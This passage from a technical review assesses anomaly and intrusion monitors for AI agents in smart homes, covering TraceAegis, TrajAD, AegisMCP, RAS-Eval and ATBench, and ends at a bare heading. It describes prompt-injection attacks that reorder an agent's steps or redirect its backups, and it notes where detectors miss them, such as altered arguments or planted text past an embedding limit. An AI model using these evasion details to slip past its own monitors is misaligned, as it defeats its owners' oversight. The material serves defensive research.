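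TraceAegis was tested at a technology company during deliberate attacks on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a planted configuration file made the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 altered sequences (94.3%), but the paper gives no false-positive rate for this test.

All three agents follow nearly fixed workflows, so a change of order is good evidence that something is wrong. TraceAegis can learn much less from a home agent that answers open-ended requests. TraceAegis might suit a fixed nightly routine, but its structural check would probably flag many new requests.

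### TrajAD and ordinary mistakes

Abnormal behaviour is often unrelated to an attack, as when an agent wastes effort by reading the same file six times. A theft, meanwhile, can be quick and free of mistakes. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a monitor specifically to detect mistakes, so the monitor's accuracy is weak evidence of how well it would detect intrusions.

TrajAD is a version of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters. It reads the agent's task, reasoning, actions and tool responses, decides whether the session is normal, and names the first faulty step. To create training data, the team changed a step in a correct session and had another model continue from there. The resulting dataset, TrajBench, has 63,484 sessions, half of them abnormal, with three types of anomaly:

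- The agent fails because of bad reasoning or a wrong action.
- It succeeds but takes unnecessary steps.
- It carries on when the task is impossible or already finished.

TrajAD achieved a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for normal and abnormal sessions) of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the original Qwen3-4B without extra training. The gain in locating errors was much larger. TrajAD identified the right step and gave a roughly matching description of the error 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.5% for the original model.

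Requiring the description makes this result more credible. Liu and colleagues found that models could name the right step in about 71.5% of cases, often by guessing. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found a similar problem in other datasets, where always choosing the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. In their own test of failed customer-service tasks, counting the steps alone gave an AUROC of 0.716.

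Some of TrajAD's performance carries over to new kinds of task. A version trained without any tasks in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated world had a macro-F1 of 83.1% on those tasks, close to the 83.8% of a model trained on all the tasks. However, it located only 38.3% of errors, compared with 52.5% for the model trained on all the tasks.

Liu and colleagues want agents to use the faulty step's number to go back to that step and retry. That works for a calculation or a draft, but a home agent can't take back a file it has already posted. TrajAD also needs the agent's reasoning, which a hub doesn't have if the agent runs in the cloud. For intrusion detection, TrajAD may be mainly useful for explaining alerts. If another monitor flags a session, TrajAD could help show whether the agent had merely got stuck in a loop.

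### Starting in a new household

A new monitor has no record of what is normal in the home, which is known as the cold-start problem. Early work on system calls provides some of the few measurements from everyday use. For *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls*, Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji (1998) recorded 2,766 print jobs on 77 computers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology over two weeks, and stored exact sequences of ten system calls instead of pairs.

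After learning from 700 jobs, which took three or four days, the monitor raised about one false alarm per 100 jobs, or two a day. Doubling the training data to 1,400 jobs halved the rate. The threshold was just low enough to detect the single attack available, so a monitor that had to catch several attacks might raise more false alarms.

A home with 50 agent sessions a day would need two weeks to collect 700 sessions and four weeks to collect 1,400. It would probably need longer to reach the same false-alarm rate, since requests to an agent vary more than print jobs do.

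A manufacturer could shorten this period by shipping a ready-made profile, but it might not fit the home well. Hofmeyr and colleagues compared the MIT profile with one for the same printing program at the University of New Mexico. The two shared only 141 sequences, 29% of MIT's and 40% of New Mexico's. They still detected the test attack almost identically, so a ready-made profile could offer some protection while the monitor learns about the home.

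A monitor that learns at home may learn an attack as normal behaviour if planted text makes the agent send data out during the first week. Hofmeyr and colleagues could rule out the attack they were studying because it required 1,000 print jobs in quick succession, but a household has no such simple check for unknown attacks. Hofmeyr and colleagues suggest collecting normal behaviour under close supervision or in an isolated environment, though the latter would miss much of what happens in a real home.

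Some early alarms are useful even when there is no intruder. Two causes of the false alarms at MIT were a missing system file, which probably stopped jobs from printing, and a full disk.

A mild response also makes early mistakes less harmful. Somayaji (2002), in *Operating System Stability and Security through Process Homeostasis*, built a Linux kernel extension that monitored short sequences of system calls and slowed down programs that behaved unusually. A home monitor could similarly delay an unfamiliar outgoing transfer for a minute while it alerts the owner. Delaying every unfamiliar call would be more annoying, especially when a call unlocks a door for someone waiting outside.

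### New tools and changed models

A profile can also become outdated, which is called drift. Abbasi and colleagues measured one cause, the arrival of new tools. They define tool coverage as the share of calls in the test data that use a tool from the training data. If the training data include every tool used in the theft except `http_post`, coverage for that session is 75%.

One study trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 synthetic agent sessions, and then reduced the coverage. Below about 50%, the ranking of the detectors reversed. Those that relied on tool names did badly because unknown tools gave them inputs that were absent from training. Replacing a random 20% of the tool names in training with a marker for "unknown" removed the reversal for the study's GRU. This change takes little effort, and any monitor based on tool names could adopt it.

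Holding out tasks while keeping the tools had little effect on their detectors. Zavrak found a much larger effect on RAS-Eval, where the AUROC of a detector that used only metadata fell from 0.898 to 0.640 when the test tasks were new. The two results may be compatible, because RAS-Eval tasks use different sets of tools and a new task can therefore also bring unfamiliar tools. In a home, a new request that uses familiar tools may therefore reduce a trained detector's performance less than a new device would.

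The detectors trained on AgentDrift did even worse on sessions from AgentDojo, another benchmark. None ranked those sessions better than chance, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. The two benchmarks share only seven tools, but they also differ in their attacks and in how their creators generated the sessions, so the difference in tools may not explain the whole failure. The result is still a reason not to ship a detector trained on a single benchmark.

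A tool can also change while keeping its name, which leaves the table of pairs unchanged. *ProbeID* (2026), which studied whether MCP tools keep behaving as they did when first approved, found seven that had drifted by its checks at 69 and 77 days. It didn't establish whether the changes were attacks or ordinary updates.

TraceAegis has the opposite problem with change, because its design lets new sessions add relations between tools but not remove old ones. If the owner replaces a cloud service, sequences that use the old service remain acceptable until someone rebuilds the profile.

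Changing a model can affect a monitor even when the tools stay the same. Naagarajan and Streif scored sessions by how far their text was from that of successful sessions. When they replaced GPT-4o, which played the customer, with a local open model, AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547. A score based on the agent's internal activations had a similar AUROC with both customer models, at 0.781 and 0.810. The experiment did not change the agent, but it shows that a text-based monitor can depend heavily on who writes the other half of the conversation.

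*Recursive Governance* (2026), a proposal for managing agents in organisations, recommends that when the model version changes, the operator suspend the agent, discard the old baseline and build a new one before returning the agent to work. Few households would accept weeks without their agent, so a home monitor would more likely keep its fixed rules active and treat its learned scores as provisional while it relearns. The monitor must also detect that the model has changed. If a cloud provider updates the model without notifying the hub, the first sign may be a rise in false alarms.

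## Whether the signal lies in structure or in content

AegisMCP uses no text from tool calls, while Trajectory Guard and TraceAegis depend on it. Because their scores come from different sessions, comparing them doesn't show how much the text adds. Zavrak measured this by training a detector twice on the same sessions, once with metadata and once with the text of arguments and responses. The study also compares neural networks that use a session's graph with classifiers that don't.

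### How RAS-Eval produces attacked sessions

Most of the data comes from *RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025), a benchmark of 80 tasks for agents, such as checking whether the user's calendar contains any events between 3 and 4 p.m. on a given day. An attack replaces the arguments of a tool call, the tool's response, or both. In the calendar task, new arguments could make the agent check the wrong day, and a false response could make a busy hour look free.

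Replacing the arguments skips the step in which planted text leads the agent to act. It is closer to tampering between the agent and the tool, which AegisMCP's threat model doesn't cover.

Fu and colleagues wrote 58 groups of attack templates, two for each of 29 tools, and combined them across the tools in each task. A task that uses *n* tools has 2*n* places to attack, so the largest possible number of attacks is

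2²ⁿ − 1

This gives 3 attacks for a task with one tool, 15 for two tools, 63 for three and 255 for four. Tasks with many tools can therefore supply far more attacked sessions than tasks with few. The method is also weighted towards attacks that alter both arguments and responses, which make up 49 of the 63 for a three-tool task.

In Zavrak's data, 81.9% of attacks alter both arguments and responses, 11.1% alter only responses and 7.2% alter only arguments. The paper calls the combined kind the most common in practice, but its share comes from how the benchmark multiplies templates, so it is not evidence of what real attackers do.

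The data include 605 benign sessions from eight language models and 3,797 attacked sessions, all from one model, GLM-4-Flash. About 86% of the sessions are attacks, so a monitor that flagged everything would have 86% precision. AUROC and the false-positive rate (FPR) are therefore more informative than precision or average precision (AP).

### What the classifiers receive

The metadata for each call consist of the tool's name, a hash of the arguments scaled to between 0 and 1, and the length of the response. For the text version, the small embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 converts the arguments and the response into 384 numbers each. It processes at most the first 512 characters of each. In the theft, that would cover about a tenth of the 4,812-character configuration. An attacker who controlled a response could also place instructions past that limit.

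Zavrak tested a graph convolutional network (GCN), a graph attention network (GAT), which learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GraphSAGE on the session graphs. After two rounds of exchange between neighbours, each network combines the calls by taking the average and the maximum at each position in their vectors. If two calls have the vectors (0.2, 0.9) and (0.6, 0.1), the average is (0.4, 0.5) and the maximum is (0.6, 0.9), regardless of the order of the two vectors.

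A fourth network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), does not use the graph and combines the calls' original numbers in the same way. XGBoost, a random forest, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM) receive the same input as the MLP. All five classifiers treat a session as an unordered collection of texts.

### Results on new tasks

On tasks absent from training, GraphSAGE had an AUROC of 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with text. The table shows results for all eight classifiers with text.

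| Classifier | Uses the graph? | AUROC | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | No | 0.975 | 92.7% | 7.1% |
| Random forest | No | 0.974 | 96.6% | 19.1% |
| GraphSAGE | Yes | 0.917 | 76.9% | 10.7% |
| Logistic regression | No | 0.917 | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| GCN | Yes | 0.902 | 78.9% | 13.1% |
| MLP | No | 0.896 | 77.3% | 14.3% |
| GAT | Yes | 0.891 | 83.2% | 17.8% |
| Linear SVM | No | 0.891 | 77.7% | 18.0% |

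The graph adds little here. The MLP scores between two of the graph networks, and the four neural networks differ by at most 2.6 percentage points over three runs. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, equals the best graph network. This result applies to Zavrak's edges, which have no direction and can miss the real flow of data, as the worked example of the theft showed, so a better graph might still help.

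The evidence that metadata are useless is weaker. The 0.640 score has a standard deviation of 0.106, so it varied a lot between runs. Zavrak attributes it to GraphSAGE in one table and to GAT in another. Zavrak also claims that metadata fail regardless of architecture, but the only other metadata result on new tasks is 0.510, for a pretrained GAT. XGBoost beat GraphSAGE by 5.8 points on text and might have done better on metadata too, but Zavrak reports no such test. The paper also defines a combination of metadata and text but gives no results for it.

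Even XGBoost, with a 7.1% FPR, would raise three or four false alarms a day in a home with 50 sessions daily. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack, only about one alert in 78 would be real. A stricter threshold would reduce both false alarms and recall, but the paper doesn't report recall at an FPR of 2% or below, the range a home monitor would need.

All these scores are for finished sessions. XGBoost would be fairly easy to adapt for online use, since a monitor can update an average and a maximum after every call. But its accuracy partway through a session is unknown, and the first few calls may contain much less evidence than the whole session.

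### Why random splits raise the score

Researchers often divide sessions into training and test sets at random. If several sessions come from the same task, most tasks will then appear in both sets, and a classifier can score well by recognising the task. A task-disjoint split puts all the sessions of a task in the same set.

Suppose a benchmark has three tasks, each with eight benign sessions and the largest number of attacks that RAS-Eval's formula allows.

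| Task | Tools | Benign | Attacked | Share attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show today's calendar | `read_calendar` | 8 | 3 | 27% |
| Check the configuration | `read_config`, `log` | 8 | 15 | 65% |
| Back up the configuration | `read_config`, `summarize`, `http_post` | 8 | 63 | 89% |

With a random split, a classifier can learn these shares from the training set and use them as scores. Every session that calls `read_calendar` gets about 0.27, whether or not it was attacked, and every backup session gets about 0.89. If ties count as half, this classifier has an AUROC of about 0.75 without having learned anything about attacks.

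When the training set contains the first two tasks and the test set contains the backup task, all 71 test sessions use the same three tools. A classifier whose only input is which tools a session used must therefore give them all the same score, so its AUROC drops to 0.5.

Zavrak used 70% of the 80 tasks for training, 10% for validation and 20% (only 16 tasks) for testing. The table compares the AUROC on this split with that on a random split.

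| Input | Random split | Task-disjoint split | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 0.898 | 0.640 | 0.258 |
| Text (GAT) | 0.992 | 0.891 | 0.101 |

Text lost less than metadata but still lost 10 points, so it also seems to allow some memorisation.

The drop for metadata may come partly from tools absent from training, so masking some tool names, as Abbasi and colleagues did, might have reduced it.

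Missing tool calls can be a sign of an attack, but they are also harder to detect when a monitor is tested on new tasks. Fu and colleagues found that agents left out at least one required tool in 25% of runs without an attack and 76% of runs with one. The attacked runs used a single model and probably included more tasks with several tools, so the attacks may not account for the whole increase. Still, the figures don't fit Zavrak's premise that such attacks leave structure unchanged. A monitor can recognise a missing call only if it knows which calls the task needs.

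### Recall depends on what the attacker alters

In one run with GraphSAGE and text, Zavrak broke down recall by the part of the call that the attack had changed.

| What the attack altered | Test sessions | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments and responses | 527 | 86.9% |
| Responses only | 77 | 81.8% |
| Arguments only | 57 | 36.8% |

According to Zavrak, recall on changed arguments is low because a different file path or document number barely changes their embedding. The estimate is imprecise, since 21 detections out of 57 give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 26% to 50%, but even 50% would be far below the recall on altered responses. If the three kinds of attack were equally common, overall recall would be about 69%. XGBoost may do better on changed arguments, but the paper gives the breakdown only for GraphSAGE.

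In a home, an attacker can redirect a backup by changing only the address in `http_post`. The attacker's address and the owner's can have similar embeddings, so a monitor that reads text might miss the change. An allow-list compares addresses exactly, so such a monitor would still benefit from AegisMCP's record of destinations.

### Other explanations for the text scores

A task-disjoint split doesn't separate the attack templates. Fu and colleagues deliberately used identical injected content for each tool, so a test session from a new task can contain the same planted text as a training session. A classifier could recognise that text without learning anything that helps detect newly written attacks. Holding out templates as well as tasks would test for this and probably lower the scores.

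A classifier could also separate attacked from benign sessions by recognising which model produced them. Every attacked session comes from GLM-4-Flash, while the benign sessions come from eight models, including GLM-4-Flash. If those eight contributed equally, a classifier that only recognised GLM-4-Flash would rank seven-eighths of the benign sessions correctly and tie on the rest, for an AUROC of 0.94. That is higher than GraphSAGE's 0.917 but lower than XGBoost's 0.975.

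Zavrak checked whether metadata reveal the model and found that they don't (AUROC 0.41). The check didn't cover text, where a model's style is more likely to show. Zavrak acknowledges this gap and says the released data contain too few benign GLM-4-Flash sessions to test that model alone. Running the 80 benign tasks several more times on GLM-4-Flash would make that test possible.

Session length is another possible clue. Tasks with more tools have many more attacks, and the maximum of each number in an embedding can only stay the same or rise as a session gains calls, so the combined vector may roughly indicate session length. A baseline that only counts calls would show how much this matters, but the paper doesn't include one.

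### ATBench is much harder

Zavrak also tested the classifiers on ATBench, where the random forest did best with an AUROC of 0.784. It caught 61% of the unsafe sessions and flagged 21% of the safe ones. GraphSAGE had an AUROC of 0.762 and XGBoost 0.758.

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 1,000 sessions, 503 safe and 497 unsafe. A language model simulated the user, the agent and the tools, and five people then reviewed the whole set. The sessions draw on 2,084 tools, so a classifier can't learn much about any one of them. In some sessions, a risk appears early and takes effect only several turns later.

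The scenarios come in safe and unsafe versions. In a safe version, the risk may be absent, or the agent may encounter it and handle it correctly. A safe session can therefore contain planted instructions, so the monitor has to determine whether the agent obeyed them, not just detect them. Some unsafe sessions involve no attacker, only a mistake by the agent.

Zavrak's features omit much of the evidence for that judgement. They cover the start of each argument and response but not the user's request or the agent's replies. The sessions also have a median of only two or three tool calls.

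Zavrak split ATBench at random, reasoning that it has no shared tasks. But the paired scenarios are a kind of shared task, and a random split can put one version in the training set and the other in the test set. Memorisation could then lower the score, because a classifier that recognised a scenario from training would tend to give the test session the wrong label. Keeping each pair in the same set would avoid this.

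Large language models also struggled with ATBench. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 classified 73.7% of sessions correctly, with an F1 of 76.7%. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 40% of the safe sessions. Gemini 3 Flash was slightly more accurate, at 76.4%, and flagged about 18% of the safe sessions. AgentDoG, a specialised model with four billion parameters, caught 88.9% of the unsafe sessions but flagged about 61% of the safe ones.

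The random forest's accuracy works out to about 70%, close to GPT-5.4's. But it was trained on other ATBench sessions, an advantage the general-purpose models apparently lacked, so the similar accuracy doesn't show that it would do as well as they would on unfamiliar agents.

ATBench is entirely synthetic and in English, and its sessions aren't specific to smart homes. *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026) extends ATBench's method to two existing agent systems. The OpenClaw version may be more useful for home monitors, since SwitchBot planned to support OpenClaw on its hub.

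### Why metadata work better for AegisMCP

AegisMCP's AUROC of 0.985 and Zavrak's 0.640 come from tests with different attacks, so they may not conflict. AegisMCP's templates make an agent install a server, contact a new address or add calls to a session, all of which leave traces in metadata. RAS-Eval mostly changes the text within calls that the task already requires. If a calendar tool falsely reports that the afternoon is free, the tool and destination stay the same, and the response may be about as long as the true one.

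The two papers also use "metadata" differently. Zhan and colleagues record destinations, byte counts, times, servers and installs as well as tool names. Of these, Zavrak records only tool names and the length of responses. In Zavrak's metadata, an `http_post` to the owner's server differs from one to a thief's server mainly in its argument hash, which doesn't show whether the server is familiar.

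| Change in the session | Likely evidence in AegisMCP's metadata | Likely evidence in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent installs a server and uses it | Install event and new address | Server's name and address |
| Backup goes to a thief's server | New address | Slightly different argument |
| Tool returns false information | Little or none | Altered response |
| Theft goes to a familiar shared drive | Unusual sequence, perhaps | Private data in the arguments |

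Because of these differences, Zavrak's result doesn't show that AegisMCP misses most of its intended targets. It does suggest that households that forbid text inspection give up most of their protection against false tool responses.

Memorisation may still explain part of AegisMCP's success, because its training and test sets can share attack templates. The 25.8-point drop on RAS-Eval shows how large this effect can be, but nobody has tested AegisMCP on new templates, so the effect on its score is unknown.

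### Conflicting results on pretraining

Zhan and colleagues found that AP fell by more than 20 points when they removed AegisMCP's pretraining. Zavrak found almost no benefit from pretraining on benign sessions.

Zavrak's method makes two altered copies of each session graph by hiding 20% of the features and removing 20% of the edges. The network learns to give copies of the same session similar vectors. In its usual form, the loss for one copy is

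ℓ = −log [exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(sₖ/τ)]

where s⁺ is the similarity to the matching copy, the sum covers that copy and the copies of other sessions, and τ is 0.5. If the similarity is 0.9 to the matching copy and 0.1 to a single other one, the loss is 0.18. Reversing the two raises it to 1.78.

Zavrak then trained the network on labelled sessions and compared it with a GAT that had no pretraining. These are the AUROCs for text on RAS-Eval:

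| Share of labels used | With pretraining | Without pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.547 | 0.584 |
| 5% | 0.556 | 0.707 |
| 10% | 0.686 | 0.800 |
| 25% | 0.796 | 0.827 |
| 100% | 0.939 | 0.944 |

Pretraining did worst with 5% and 10% of the labels, even though it should help most when labels are scarce. This may be because it teaches the network to treat two copies of a session as the same even when some of their features differ, and an attack that changes one argument produces a similarly small difference. The text embeddings also come from a model already trained on large amounts of text, so a second round of pretraining has less to add. That can't be the whole explanation, because the pretrained GAT did no better than guessing on metadata.

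AegisMCP's pretraining has a different goal, which is to teach the network to tell hidden edges from invented ones. Some of the attacks in its dataset create unusual edges, such as those from an install. AegisMCP also had tens of thousands of scripted sessions available, while RAS-Eval has only 605 benign ones. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, as could the fact that one paper reports AP and the other AUROC. Running both kinds of pretraining on both datasets would narrow down the possible explanations.

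### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could run some checks without collecting new sessions. They could run XGBoost on RAS-Eval's metadata, add a baseline that counts calls, and hold out attack templates as well as tasks. They could also retrain AegisMCP with some benign routines and attack templates reserved for testing.

Settling whether the signal lies in structure or in content would require a new dataset that records both AegisMCP's full metadata and the text of every call. The same language models should produce both the benign and the attacked sessions. Some attacks would change only the text of a response, some would change only a destination, and others would add calls or install a server. Each attack would need a benign counterpart with a similar change, such as an owner's request for a first backup to a new server. Otherwise, a detector could succeed just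 by flagging anything new.

Researchers would then train the same classifier separately on Zavrak's metadata, AegisMCP's metadata, and the text, and then on all three together. They would test it on new tasks and new attack templates, with a random split for comparison.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| The type of attack matters most | On new templates, AegisMCP's metadata reveal added calls and new addresses but not altered responses |
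| Zavrak's metadata lack useful facts | AegisMCP's metadata do much better on the same attacks |
| AegisMCP memorised its templates | Its recall falls sharply on new templates |

More than one of these could be true. The dataset would also need far more benign sessions than RAS-Eval has. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms in 1,000 independent benign sessions, the 95% upper limit on its false positive rate would be about 0.3%, which allows roughly one false alarm a week in a home with 50 sessions a day.

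## Compute, energy and delay on small devices

The neural network in AegisMCP scores a window in less than a millisecond, yet an alert can arrive about 12 seconds after the call that caused it. The model's run time is only one of the costs of a monitor. Zhan and colleagues give these figures for the mini-PC with the four-core Intel N150 processor:

| Cost | Reported figure |
|---|---|
| Running the graph network | 0.69 ms per window at the 95th percentile |
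| Running the random forest, Lite-F | About 0.03 ms |
| Building the window's graph | Less than a second |
| Waiting for the window to close | Up to 10 s, plus 2 s for late records |
| Size of the graph network | 187 KB |
| Processor use | About 32% on average, with four worker threads |
| Power during inference | About 23.4 W |
| Collecting the events | "Negligible", with no figure |

A 95th percentile of 0.69 ms means that 95% of windows took no longer than that. At one window every ten seconds, the model would occupy one processor core about 0.007% of the time. The 32% figure therefore can't describe the model's everyday load. It probably comes from a test that replayed many windows quickly, or includes other programs on the machine.

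The 187 KB covers only the model file. A running monitor also needs software to execute the model (ONNX Runtime), a small database engine (DuckDB), a table of node numbers that grows with each new address, and its memory of earlier edges. The paper gives no total. It calls the mini-PC "router-class", but the machine's 16 GB of memory is far more than most home routers have, so the test doesn't show that AegisMCP would fit on one.

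The overhead of collecting data is also uncertain. It could plausibly be low, because AegisMCP's proxy parses only MCP messages and its network monitor filters out most traffic. The kernel monitors described earlier typically added a few percent to the running time of their test tasks.

### Storing numbers in eight bits

AegisMCP's model is small partly because it uses INT8 quantisation, which replaces 32-bit floating-point numbers with 8-bit integers. In a simple version, each weight *w* becomes

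q = round(w / s)

where *s* is a scale that maps the largest weight to 127. The model later treats the weight as *s* × *q*. If the largest weight is 0.635, *s* is 0.005. A weight of 0.3127 then becomes 63, which stands for 0.315. No weight changes by more than half of *s*, or 0.0025. But a single weight of 12.7 would raise *s* to 0.1, and 0.3127 would become 0.3.

A 187 KB file can hold at most about 187,000 weights at 8 bits each. At 32 bits each, they would take about 750 KB, which would also fit easily on a mini-PC. Quantisation matters more for models that read text. In *Signed but Steerable*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) ran a small text encoder, probably a version of MiniLM, on a Raspberry Pi 5. At full precision, the encoder converted 1,745 passages into embeddings in 72.9 seconds, or about 42 ms each. With INT8, which makes the numbers a quarter of the size, it took 41.6 seconds,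 or about 24 ms each, and was 1.75 times as fast.

The values that pass through the network need scales too. Static quantisation fixes those scales in advance from sample data, while dynamic quantisation calculates them from each input. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found that dynamic INT8 results can change with the number of texts processed together and the type of processor. The same session could therefore score just below the alert threshold on a Raspberry Pi and just above it on a mini-PC.

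The rounding can also hide small differences in meaning. The team measured the angle between the INT8 and full-precision vectors of the same text, and set a limit that 99.9% of texts stayed within. For 98% to 100% of search queries, that limit was wider than the gap between the best match and the next best. Most texts will shift by less than the limit, but a monitor that must distinguish the owner's backup address from a thief's has little room for error. Developers should set the monitor's thresholds using the quantised model that will run on the hub. Zhan and colleagues don't compare AegisMCP's accuracy before and after quantisation.

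### Scoring fewer edges and using two stages

AegisMCP's filter saves time by skipping recently recorded edges. This makes sense when thousands of edges arrive each second, a rate the detector handled in bursts during testing. A home with 50 sessions a day and five events in each would produce 250 edges a day. For such a home, the filter saves almost no time and can hide repeated thefts, so scoring every edge would be better.

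Another way to save time is to run a cheap model first and a larger one only when the cheap model finds something suspicious. If the first model takes c₁, the second takes c₂, and a share *p* of cases reaches the second, the average time is

c = c₁ + p × c₂

AegisMCP can use its random forest in this way to decide when to run the graph network. If 5% of windows reach the second stage, the average time per window is 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.69, or about 0.065 ms. This saves only about 5.4 seconds of processor time a day, which isn't worth the extra complexity.

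The saving is much larger when the second stage is slower. If the second stage is a language model that takes 600 ms, sending it only 5% of sessions cuts the average delay from 600 ms to about 30 ms. Recall falls, however, because the second stage can't detect an attack that never reaches it. If the first stage forwards 90% of attacks and the second detects 90% of those, overall recall is 81%. The first stage should therefore have a low threshold, even if it forwards many harmless sessions.

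The first stage's input must also contain evidence of the attacks that the second stage is meant to find. A filter that uses only metadata would rarely send the second stage a session in which a tool returned a false result of the usual length. AegisMCP's "Lite" profile relies less on a learned filter because it always keeps installs, outgoing connections and sensitive calls. But it drops other events, so someone has to decide in advance which tools are sensitive.

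### Problems with the energy figures

Zhan and colleagues measured power with Running Average Power Limit (RAPL), a set of counters that record how much energy an Intel processor uses. The counters don't cover the rest of the computer.

| Method | Readings | Duration | Average power | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 3 | 0.53 s | 21.3 W | 11.9 J |
| GraphSAGE | 4 | 0.92 s | 23.4 W | 21.5 J |
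| Lite | 6 | 1.29 s | 22.4 W | 30.0 J |
| Traffic XGBoost | 6 | 1.47 s | 22.8 W | 33.4 J |
| R-GCN | 18 | 4.32 s | 22.3 W | 96.4 J |
| GCN | 18 | 4.43 s | 22.3 W | 98.8 J |
| GRU | 21 | 5.05 s | 21.8 W | 110.2 J |

The paper lists 3 to 21 "samples" per method. These appear to be single power readings rather than repeated runs, because the team took a reading every 250 ms and 18 readings would cover about 4.5 seconds. Each row probably describes one run, so the variation in duration between runs is unknown. The order of the first few methods could easily change in a second run. Power hardly differs between methods, so the energy ranking almost entirely reflects duration.

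"Lite" is also ambiguous. If it means the random forest, that model took longer than GraphSAGE here, even though GraphSAGE's run time per window was about 23 times as long. Loading software and data may take up much of the time in each run.

It is also unclear how many windows each run processed. At 0.69 ms each, GraphSAGE could score more than 1,300 windows in 0.92 seconds, or it could spend nearly all that time starting up and then score one. The two cases lead to very different estimates for a day of 8,640 windows:

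- If the hub started the detector afresh for every window and used 21.5 J each time, it would need about 52 watt-hours a day, equivalent to a constant 2.1 W.
- If the detector stayed loaded and drew 23.4 W for 0.69 ms per window, it would need about 0.04 watt-hours a day.

The measurements also lack an idle baseline, taken with the detector switched off. Home Assistant and a message broker were running on the same mini-PC. The rules-only filter, which does very little calculation, drew only 2.1 W less than GraphSAGE. Most of the 23.4 W may therefore be unrelated to the graph network.

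The power readings are surprisingly high for this processor. Notebookcheck lists the N150's thermal design power as 6 W, about a quarter of GraphSAGE's average, but the processor can draw more than this rating. In a datasheet for a newer processor family, Intel (2026) defines the similar "base power" as an average under a specified workload. Computer makers also set their own power limits. Notebookcheck reports that the Beelink EQ14, an N150 mini-PC, allows 20 W continuously and 25 W in short bursts, while the Ninkear Mbox 11 allows at most 15 W.

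A machine like the Beelink could therefore draw AegisMCP's average power levels for a few seconds, but one like the Ninkear could not. The start-up peaks of about 28 W in the paper's power chart exceed even the Beelink's limit.

A processor power draw of 23 W is also hard to reconcile with a processor that was about one-third busy. Figures in LinuxLinks' *Minisforum M2* imply that a complete computer with the N100, the N150's predecessor, drew about 12.9 W under light load. IdleWatt's *GMKtec G5*, a weaker source because it is a page of compiled figures, gives 7 to 9 W at idle and 24 to 28 W under load for a complete N150 machine. A draw of 23 W by the processor alone would therefore suggest a machine close to full load. Short bursts at full speed or a measurement error could explain the discrepancy.

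Measuring the whole machine's power for an hour with the detector on and an hour with it off would show how much energy the detector adds. A hub that idles at 8 W uses 192 watt-hours a day. If the detector stays loaded, its model probably adds too little to notice.

### Monitors that read text

Analyzing text takes far more computation than analyzing AegisMCP's metadata. Advani measured Trajectory Guard at 161 ms per session on a 2.0 GHz Intel Xeon server processor and 32 ms on an Nvidia T4 graphics processor. The language models he tested as judges took 557 to 892 ms. His claim that Trajectory Guard is 17 to 27 times faster than those judges is based on the T4 time. On the Xeon, it was only about 3.5 to 5.5 times faster.

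Text monitors often use all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the embedding model in both Trajectory Guard and Zavrak's detector. *Stale, Misattributed, or Late* (2026), a study of memory for personal assistants, reports that this model took a median of 17.6 ms to encode one query on an Apple M2 laptop's processor. The small encoder's speed on the Raspberry Pi is a better guide to speed on a cheap hub.

| Model | Input | Time | Hardware |
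|---|---|---|---|
| AegisMCP, random forest | Not specified | About 0.03 ms | Intel N150 |
| AegisMCP, graph network | Ten-second window | 0.69 ms (95th percentile) | Intel N150 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | One query | 17.6 ms (median) | Apple M2 |
| Small encoder, INT8 | One passage | 24 ms (average) | Raspberry Pi 5 |
| Small encoder, full precision | One passage | 42 ms (average) | Raspberry Pi 5 |
| Trajectory Guard | One session | 32 ms | Nvidia T4 |
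| Trajectory Guard | One session | 161 ms | Intel Xeon |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | One session | 557 ms | Cloud service |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | One session | 603 ms | Cloud service |
| GPT-4o mini | One session | 735 ms | Cloud service |
| Phi-3-mini | One session | 892 ms | Nvidia A100 |

These times can't be used to rank the monitors. A Xeon server and a Raspberry Pi differ in clock speed, memory and the instructions they use for small integers, and these differences affect some models more than others. The cloud times include the trip across the internet and any queue at the provider, but running a model in the cloud uses almost none of the hub's processor. The inputs differ too, since a session contains several texts and a window may contain no new events. A fair comparison would run every monitor on the same N150 or Raspberry Pi with the same sessions, and include the time to collect and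 prepare the data.

Zavrak's method embeds the arguments and response of each call, so the theft's four calls produce eight texts. At the Raspberry Pi's 24 to 42 ms per text, embedding them all would take roughly 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. A monitor could do most of this work while the agent waited for its language model. Just before `http_post`, only that call's arguments would still need embedding, so the added delay would be 24 to 42 ms plus the classifier's running time.

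A larger encoder could make this impractical. In an earlier study, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis needed about 29 minutes to embed 950 passages on the Pi's processor, or 1.8 seconds each. At that speed, embedding the eight texts in the theft would take about 15 seconds.

The monitor may also slow the agent when both run on the same processor. On the Pi, a local language model produced text 23% to 31% more slowly while the small encoder was checking stored documents. Embedding one session would slow the agent only briefly, but a monitor that ran all the time would slow it noticeably.

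A model that needs a lot of memory doesn't always take long to run. The smaller of the two encoders in *Bekko Embedding* (2026) has 106 million parameters, but about 98 million of them are in a table with one row for each word or part of a word. The model looks up only the rows it needs, so the calculation depends mainly on the other 7.7 million or so. Even with the table in INT8, the distributed file is 124 MiB, roughly 700 times the size of AegisMCP's graph network. This is manageable on a Raspberry Pi with several gigabytes of memory, but probably not on a basic router.

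### From the call to the alert

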